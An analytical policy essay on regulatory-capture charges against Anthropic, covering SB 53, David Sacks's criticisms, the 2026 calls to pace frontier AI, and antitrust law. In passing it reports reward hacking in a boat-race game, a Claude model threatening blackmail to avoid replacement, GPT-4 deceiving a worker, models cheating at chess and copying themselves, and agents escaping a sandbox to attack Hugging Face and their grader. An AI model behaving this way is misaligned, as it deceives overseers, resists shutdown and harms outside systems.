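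METR's published work gives some idea of whether these ties have made it lenient. METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. These findings embarrass Anthropic without making its models look more powerful, so neither friendship nor a wish to generate hype explains them well. A later METR report found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, though with wide uncertainty. That finding is alarming, but it may also appeal to investors. Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version leaves out some key findings.

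No conclusion METR could reach would count against Bass's theory. Under that theory, if METR reassures the public, it is protecting Anthropic, and if it alarms the public, it is feeding the fear that funds the network.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, announced on X that he had resigned because the industry was "gambling with our lives". He called for a pause in AI development. According to the Townhall column, 165 million people viewed the post (the figure more likely counts views, not people), and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency.

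Erickson suggests that the funders' network made Coxon famous. He notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the post, and that Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. He also says that the first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people who run groups funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wilcox (2026), in an opinion piece for The Blaze, adds that the communications firm DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day and had worked with other prominent people who warn of catastrophe.

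Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over similar concerns, told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation, the Los Angeles Times reports. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, received about $2 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*. But people who publicly accuse a powerful employer often seek advice and arrange press coverage in advance. Such planning doesn't show that Coxon was insincere, let alone that Anthropic or its investors put him up to it.

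The identity of the first three accounts is weak evidence too. People who run AI safety groups are the most likely to notice a post about AI safety, and the fund has supported many of those groups. If half of the people who follow the subject closely run or work for groups that the fund supports, the first three accounts would all belong to such people by chance one time in eight. The true proportion may be lower, which would make the pattern more surprising, but even if these people deliberately spread the post, they could have done so out of conviction.

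Erickson also cites Parker Thayer, who sampled 3,500 accounts that had reposted Coxon and found that 76% were foreign. Most of X's users live outside the United States, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reposts were unusual. Erickson doesn't compare it with the foreign share for other English-language posts of similar reach. Foreign accounts also aren't necessarily fake. If a foreign government had promoted the post, that would be a different accusation from Erickson's, since he blames Anthropic's investors.

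NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Anthropic was about two months from going public, so he may have given up a lot of money. He gained fame, which some people value more than money, but his sacrifice is still better evidence of sincerity than anything an executive who kept his shares has said.

Anthropic may still have benefited. The Associated Press reported that AI companies used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders just before they sold shares to the public. Kokotajlo criticized the companies' talk as a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to do something good.

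### What a money trail can establish

Grant records can prove that someone has a conflict of interest, which requires only two potentially competing interests, but they cannot prove that the money changed what anyone said. Funders tend to choose people who already agree with them, so grants and shared opinions will often go together even if the grants changed nobody's mind. The investment in Anthropic may also have come from a belief the investor already held. Someone who feared AI in 2021 might have given money to safety researchers and also invested in a company that promised to be careful.

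The order of events supports this explanation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a research centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, five years before Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Neither funder can have begun this work to raise the value of Anthropic shares, which did not yet exist. The early grants don't show that later ones were equally disinterested, though. A rising share price gives a foundation more money to spend, but also a larger financial stake to protect.

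The recipients' actions also count against the claim that investors run these groups for Anthropic's benefit. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in a form that Anthropic refused to support, and Kokotajlo attacks the companies' proposals while taking money that comes from an Anthropic investor. Safety advocates also criticised a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. A critic could answer that radical groups make Anthropic's milder proposals look reasonable. That does happen in politics, but showing it here would take evidence beyond the grants themselves.

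Shared funding can also link people who disagree about nearly everything. In July 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $189,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Longterm Wiki. Dean Ball, who objects to computing-power thresholds, later joined the think tank. By the standard Erickson applies to Coxon's first promoters, Ball would also belong to Anthropic's network.

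The funders usually reply that they disclose their conflicts. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Disclosure lets outsiders discount what an organisation says, but only recusal or selling the shares would remove the conflict. The refusal to name the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's shares is hard to defend, because its grantees and their readers have good reason to want to know.

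The accusers have financial interests and funders too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz has helped fund a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. Thayer has worked for the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that has received grants from the Bradley Foundation. The center publishes InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and describes Coefficient as "left-of-center". These backers presumably chose people who already agreed with them, just as Coefficient did. Coefficient's network is easy to map because it publishes a database of its grants. Venture capital firms have no duty to publish the same level of detail about their spending to influence AI policy.

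## Anthropic, David Sacks and California's SB 53

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The company had just supported SB 53, the milder bill that Scott Wiener introduced after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Much of what Sacks said can be checked against the law's text, whereas people arguing about Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had to guess at the details because it never became a bill.

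### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, started the argument with a speech at a conference in Berkeley, which he published in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

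Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and gave reasons. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Instead, it drove in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire, because that scored more points. Clark thought today's language models had the same basic problem. He added that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI was beginning to write parts of the code for its successors.

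Clark asked for much less than Altman had in 2023. He told his audience to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems, but he did not call for licensing. He wanted transparency rules in place before a crisis, and he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". This could mean that he hoped for a better-informed response or that he was planning to exploit a crisis. Clark also questioned his opponents' motives, saying that some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

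Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks had been more generous in May on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. The episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, was unfriendly to people who worry about AI. But a critical review, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, credited the hosts with repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk is real. By that account, Sacks disputed the scale of the risk. If he thinks the danger is legitimate, he can't infer bad faith from Anthropic's warnings alone. He would need to show that Anthropic describes the danger as greater than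 its executives believe it is.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He feared that without such rules, AI might eventually face restrictive regulation like the nuclear industry's.

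Investors and officials then took sides. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reported that Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, had called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Greylock had invested in Anthropic, as Hoffman himself said, so his praise is weak evidence. Sacks answered by attacking Hoffman's political spending, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the network claim, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to regulate the whole country.

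On 21 October Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which did not name Sacks. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That argument is incomplete because Anthropic's interests differ between start-ups that build apps on Claude, which are customers, and those that train their own models, which may be rivals.

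Sacks was no more disinterested than Hoffman. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. In November he discussed a "regulatory capture playbook" with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on their firm's podcast (a16z's *David Sacks*, 2025). The firm had opposed SB 1047 and holds stakes in many AI start-ups. None of this makes Sacks wrong about Anthropic.

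### Who was behind the state bills

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the state Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). He added the main transparency duties in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, eight months after its introduction and five days before the legislature's final vote, but said it would have preferred federal rules. Such a late endorsement makes it unlikely that Anthropic was principally responsible for the bill, though the company could have helped shape it before endorsing it.

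The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Many of its duties came from a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 might protect big technology companies, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic has since hired as its first chief global affairs officer. Critics can fairly ask about that appointment, but it would explain the group's recommendations only if Cuéllar had expected the job or wanted to please a future employer, and he was one of three leaders.

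By Amodei's account, Anthropic influenced at least one part of the bill by proposing an early form of the revenue exemption. That contribution made the bill easier on start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents.

The committee's analysis of the bill cites as evidence a test result that Anthropic itself published. Researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. Anthropic supported the bill a few months after publishing the result. This is probably the closest link between "fear-mongering" and state law, but the committee would have had a case for the bill without Claude. The same passage cites GPT-4 deceiving a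 human worker during a test, and models from several developers cheating at chess or trying to copy themselves.

Sacks has a better argument here with his claim about the network than with his claim about the company. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly 50 supporters as of 9 September, and Anthropic was not yet among them. The list includes Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start, all of which have received money from funders with ties to Anthropic. It also includes the state's labour federation, the University of California and the California Democratic Party, which had an interest in regulating technology companies independent of Anthropic's investors.

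New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The act requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

Sacks may have had more than these two laws in mind, since state legislators also write bills on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software. But Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe have little to do with most of those subjects. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Anthropic's support may have helped Newsom sign SB 53 after vetoing the last bill. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly.

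### What SB 53 requires of a start-up

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". The two groups have very different duties, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

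| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
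| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state a summary, by default every three months |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe how the company deals with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company does not need state approval for the framework or official approval to release a model.

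Most AI start-ups never train a model on this scale, so the law imposes no requirements on them. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model also seems to be exempt, because the definition depends on how much computing the developer itself has used. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold has to publish a short notice, which it could probably prepare in an afternoon. Wiener's office estimated that companies training such models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

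Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who disclose serious dangers. But the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer's employees could still sue it for retaliation.

The sums are small even for the large companies. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal about 75 minutes of revenue. For a company that had just passed $500 million, it would equal about 17 hours. The burden would be heavier for the smaller company, but it wouldn't put either out of business. SB 1047 could have led to a penalty of 10% of what a company spent on computing to train a model.

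The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the safety protocols would be a heavy administrative burden on start-ups. In its letter, the group also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which is not in the final law. After the September amendments, the full protocols applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which few start-ups have.

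Its concern makes more sense as a prediction. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but it can't make them itself. Other states could also pass laws with lower thresholds, and the cost of complying with many different laws would weigh more on a young company than on Google. Amodei agreed that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 limits the patchwork a little by blocking new city and county rules on the same subject and letting the state accept equivalent federal incident-reporting standards.

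### What Anthropic stood to gain

SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do things it already did. The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the bill's demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. In December Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Viscusi's observation about cotton dust applies here, since a company that already meets a standard has a reason to want its competitors to meet it too.

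But these competitors are also large companies. Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, to "establish a level playing field" (California State Senate). If one of these companies had planned to save money by neglecting safety, SB 53 would make that somewhat harder to hide, which could benefit both Anthropic and the public. The law also binds Anthropic to its own framework, though the company can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

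Clark's comparison with nuclear power suggests another benefit, that a mild law now might prevent a harsh one later. The timing fits this reading, since Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after legislators published the last major amendments. In the preceding months, legislators had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributes these changes to the opposition's concerns, not to Anthropic's. Still, a critic worried about corrosive capture could complain that Anthropic got credit for supporting regulation once the bill posed little threat to it. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

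The case that Anthropic stands to gain commercially is stronger for chip export controls. Anthropic wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to Trump's plan, called strict export controls a crucial next step. Amodei wrote in October that "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips" was the real threat to American leadership. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified at a Senate hearing on Chinese competition that December (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

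Export controls could help Anthropic in the way Salop and Scheffman describe. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer good models and serve fewer customers, and the models they release may be worse. Many of those models are open-weight, and they put pressure on the prices American companies charge. Controls might also leave more chips for American buyers. The potential benefit to Anthropic is much larger than any from SB 53. Controls could also harm some start-ups, though not the ones Sacks seemed to have in mind. An American start-up that builds its product on a cheap Chinese model would have to pay more if that model fell behind.

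The security argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. Amodei pointed out that Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley shared his view, and neither has an obvious reason to protect Anthropic. He also said, without giving a figure, that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and that no other frontier company had done this. A company that only wanted to hurt Chinese competitors could have lobbied for export controls and kept selling to Chinese customers.

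In March 2026 Sacks combined the two subjects, saying Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot*, 2026). This is fair on chips, because export controls require sellers to get permission, but SB 53 has no such requirement for models. According to the same article, Sacks also conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors. If Anthropic's executives support regulation because they believe in it, the claim about their motive fails, and Sacks can only argue about the effects of particular rules.

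SB 53 avoids the main problem that SB 1047 posed for open-weight models. It does not make a developer responsible for what other people do to a copy of its model, and its security provision covers only "unreleased" weights. Meta could therefore publish a model's weights and still comply. Amodei later denied wanting a ban on open-weight models, though Anthropic did not sign the industry letter defending them. In August 2026 Sacks predicted that regulators would ban open models indirectly, by adopting safety standards that such models cannot meet (Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss Up*, 2026). That could happen, and an incumbent might well welcome it, but it would take a different kind of law from the one Anthropic supported in 2025.

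### What the position cost Anthropic

Anthropic's support for state regulation put it at odds with an administration that was trying to stop such regulation. Amodei had publicly opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws that summer. In early September he did not attend a White House dinner with the heads of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December he was meeting officials and senators in Washington to repair relations.

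It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Anthropic's views on safety. Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement agencies use its models for domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that he was singling out the company and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

The direct financial risk was modest. Anthropic's largest announced federal agreement at the time was worth up to $200 million over two years, or roughly 1.4% of its annual revenue rate. Losing influence could have hurt it more, since the administration decides which chips American companies may export and shapes federal AI rules. A company hoping to capture a federal regulator would normally try to stay on good terms with the people who appoint regulators. Anthropic might have expected to gain more from California or from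 a later administration, but that would have been a slow and risky plan.

Amodei was also trying to limit the damage. His October statement praised the Action Plan and the president's efforts to expand energy supplies, and quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. Some of this was plainly diplomatic. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* mocked his defence of Claude's political neutrality. But more energy for data centres and wider use of AI in government would help Anthropic and its competitors alike, so on these subjects it asked for roughly what any AI company would. Its support for SB 53 is harder to explain by the ordinary interests of an AI company, because no other major developer publicly backed the bill.

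### Marketing by fear

In April 2026 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to market its products. This is a different charge from regulatory capture, because a company that markets by fear makes its money differently from one that captures a regulator, but people often treat the two as the same. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, had already summed up the October attack as a claim that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, which he called a convenient line for people who want AI to advance faster.

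Suppose a developer announces that its new model can find security flaws in almost any software, and that criminals with such a model could shut down a bank. A bank that believes this may buy the model to check its own systems, and the developer gets paid even if no legislature acts. If the developer were attempting regulatory capture, the announcement would make it money only after lawmakers passed a rule that cost its competitors more than it cost the developer.

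The two strategies can also conflict. Frightened lawmakers might restrict the model the developer is advertising, and some customers would rather not buy a product whose maker calls it dangerous. A company could still attempt both if it expected quick sales and mild rules.

Different evidence would support each accusation. To show marketing by fear, Sacks could compare the timing of Anthropic's warnings with its product launches, look for the warnings in its sales material, and ask whether outside testers confirm the abilities it describes. Bills and lobbying records would be of little use. Clark's speech offers some support for this accusation, because he praised Anthropic's latest model as excellent at coding at nearly the same point as he warned that it sometimes seems to know what it is. But that apparent self-awareness is not an obvious reason for a company to buy a model for its programmers,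 and the blackmail test is even less of one.

SB 53 also bears on this accusation because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they exaggerate the risk or downplay it. If Anthropic invented a danger to sell Claude, California's Attorney General could sue the company under the law it had endorsed. The case would be difficult to win, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The Attorney General would probably need internal documents showing that Anthropic's staff did not believe the warning, and Sacks has not produced any.

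## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development

SB 53 required frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Less than a year after Newsom signed it, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, asked governments to help slow those developers down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September, that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

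He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The July attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a slowdown, describes how about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped an isolated test environment. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems and tried to compromise the program grading them.

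Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he did not explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The objection is fair, because although the attack is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, it is weak evidence about how soon they could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

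Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting, and that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could readily cite that phrase as evidence of self-interest, though no company would join a plan that handed its customers to rivals.

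Others had called for a slowdown before Amodei's essay. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed with proposals for American law, a month before Amodei's essay. Many of the employees who signed the letter presumably hold shares and would lose money if a slowdown hurt their companies.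 Their letter makes it harder to argue that executives invented the idea for commercial reasons.

### How a slowdown could work as a cartel

Firms in a cartel agree to compete less, usually by raising prices or cutting output, but they can also do so by improving their products more slowly. Suppose two AI companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If both cut this to $12 billion, each saves $8 billion and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better models and have no other company to switch to. If only one cuts back, it saves $8 billion but might lose $15 billion in sales. Each therefore wants to slow down only if the other does.

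People who fear a catastrophe describe the AI race much like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the comparison in its title. A company that wanted to prevent a disaster could sign the same agreement to slow down as one that wanted less competition.

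A cartel also has to catch members who cheat and restrain firms that never joined. Embedded evaluators who can see a company's training runs could detect cheating, and a law could restrain the outsiders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei calls "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" the most effective method of pacing, because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Il Foglio uses Salop and Scheffman's idea to argue that a constraint Anthropic imposes on itself gives it a competitive advantage only if the state extends it to others.

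A genuine safety agreement would also need monitoring and full coverage, since one reckless company could cause the disaster, so it is more useful to ask what the agreement restricts. A cartel would want lasting limits on cheap, harmless models that take away customers, whereas a safety agreement should restrict dangerous capabilities and relax as safeguards improve. Amodei tied the pace of development to safeguards, which is in his favour, but his proposal was too vague to judge. TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations of models.

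The companies' reactions looked more like what an entry barrier would provoke than their reactions to SB 1047 had. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told President Trump that there had been too much alarmism and that companies could choose to pace themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. But an executive gives up very little by endorsing an essay, and in September the companies had no rule to support or oppose.

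### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could fall under it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Defending the agreement on safety grounds might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court ruled that an industry can't defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

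The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, but Holland & Knight thinks it would protect pacing agreements only partially. (An agreement to do less research is an odd kind of research partnership.)

The companies have lawful ways to slow down. Any of them can do so alone. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners hope to hurt a competitor. If Congress then sets the limit, the companies need no agreement among themselves. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for talks about safety.

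Another possibility is an oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The brokerage firms pay for it. A FINRA-style body for AI could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, and public supervision would reduce the antitrust risk. But the AI companies would be paying their own regulator, and the few people qualified to run it would mostly have worked for them. The body would be easy to capture unless the supervising agency had enough expertise to overrule it.

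David Sacks rejected the companies' request on X the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" to let them "form a cartel", in a post that Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, covered on 14 September. If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". (Erick Erickson's column in Townhall, which quotes both lines, dates the post to a Friday. That can't be right, because Amodei published on a Saturday and Bolt's article appeared on the Monday.)

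Amodei's request was milder than Sacks implied. Erickson quotes him as writing that, for antitrust reasons, it would be helpful for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Miller calls this a request for an antitrust waiver. "Enable" could mean that, but the request could also mean having an official chair the discussions, which would not require suspending any law.

Sacks was right that each company could slow down without anyone's permission, but wrong to call the legal problem a pretence. In June, well before the essay, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Other critics accept that companies should talk about safety but don't want to relax the law for them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) proposes a different structure for the talks,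 under a headline summary that calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

### The leaked bill

In October the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its existing proposals written as a bill. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his statement on his blog, thezvi, and attacked it point by point.

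Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and would support its case with an independent evaluator's assessment. The court could stop the developer from releasing the model or using it internally. This is very different from the licence Altman described in 2023, because the developer could go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge to intervene.

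The bill would also have overridden some state law. Cimino said states could still protect children and whistleblowers, and their courts could hold companies liable for harm. But he thought common federal standards made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, two of the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

The draft also took its definition of catastrophe from California law, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz complained that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered any requirement under that standard. He may have overstated this, because Cimino said the draft separately required a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

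Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed more deeply about emergencies. Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent chemical or workplace hazards, and said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also pointed out that the government might have to rely on an evaluator the developer had picked. He thought Anthropic must know all this and seemed to be "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

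Mowshowitz was in effect accusing Anthropic of corrosive capture, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation. A company that wanted the government to enforce a cartel would be unlikely to write a bill under which officials must go to court before stopping anyone. The draft also applied the same procedure to Anthropic as to other companies, which counts against the charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules for others and weak ones for itself.

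Cimino defended the compromise by saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't also limit regulation, so Anthropic had to offer them something. He also said the company was still working out how to turn the ideas in Amodei's essay into law. Mowshowitz thought the timing made the compromise worse, because Democrats were about to win at least the House and Anthropic was conceding preemption just when it had less need to.

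### The five principles of November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The last column below is a rough guess at who would find each principle most burdensome.

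| Principle | What the law would do | Who would probably find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment before training, internal use or release of a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | Newer developers with few safety staff |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and let authorities block release, training or internal use | Open-weight developers, who can't recall a model |
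| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators employee-like access | Smaller developers, if they have to pay |
| Waiting period | Keep a much more capable model out of work on improving future models for 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator decides | Possibly the company in the lead |
| Pacing | Let authorities block a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its capabilities | Companies that spend little on safety |

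The November plan was closer to Altman's licence than anything Anthropic had asked for in its leaked bill or in the SB 53 debate. Sacks's phrase "permissioning regime" fits the plan fairly well, though it did not describe SB 53. Some of the plan was already in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared that power to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so onerous that generics never reach the market. The comparison works best for open-weight models, since a cautious regulator might well refuse to approve them, and less well for most start-ups, because they train nothing near the frontier.

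The effect of the waiting period depends on what counts as "much more capable". If it means more capable than any existing model, the leading company would have to keep its best model out of this research for two or three months while rivals caught up. If it means more capable than the same company's previous model, every company would have to wait and the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period on its own models, but only for those that advance the frontier. A law written the same way would mostly restrain the leading company, which was arguably Anthropic.

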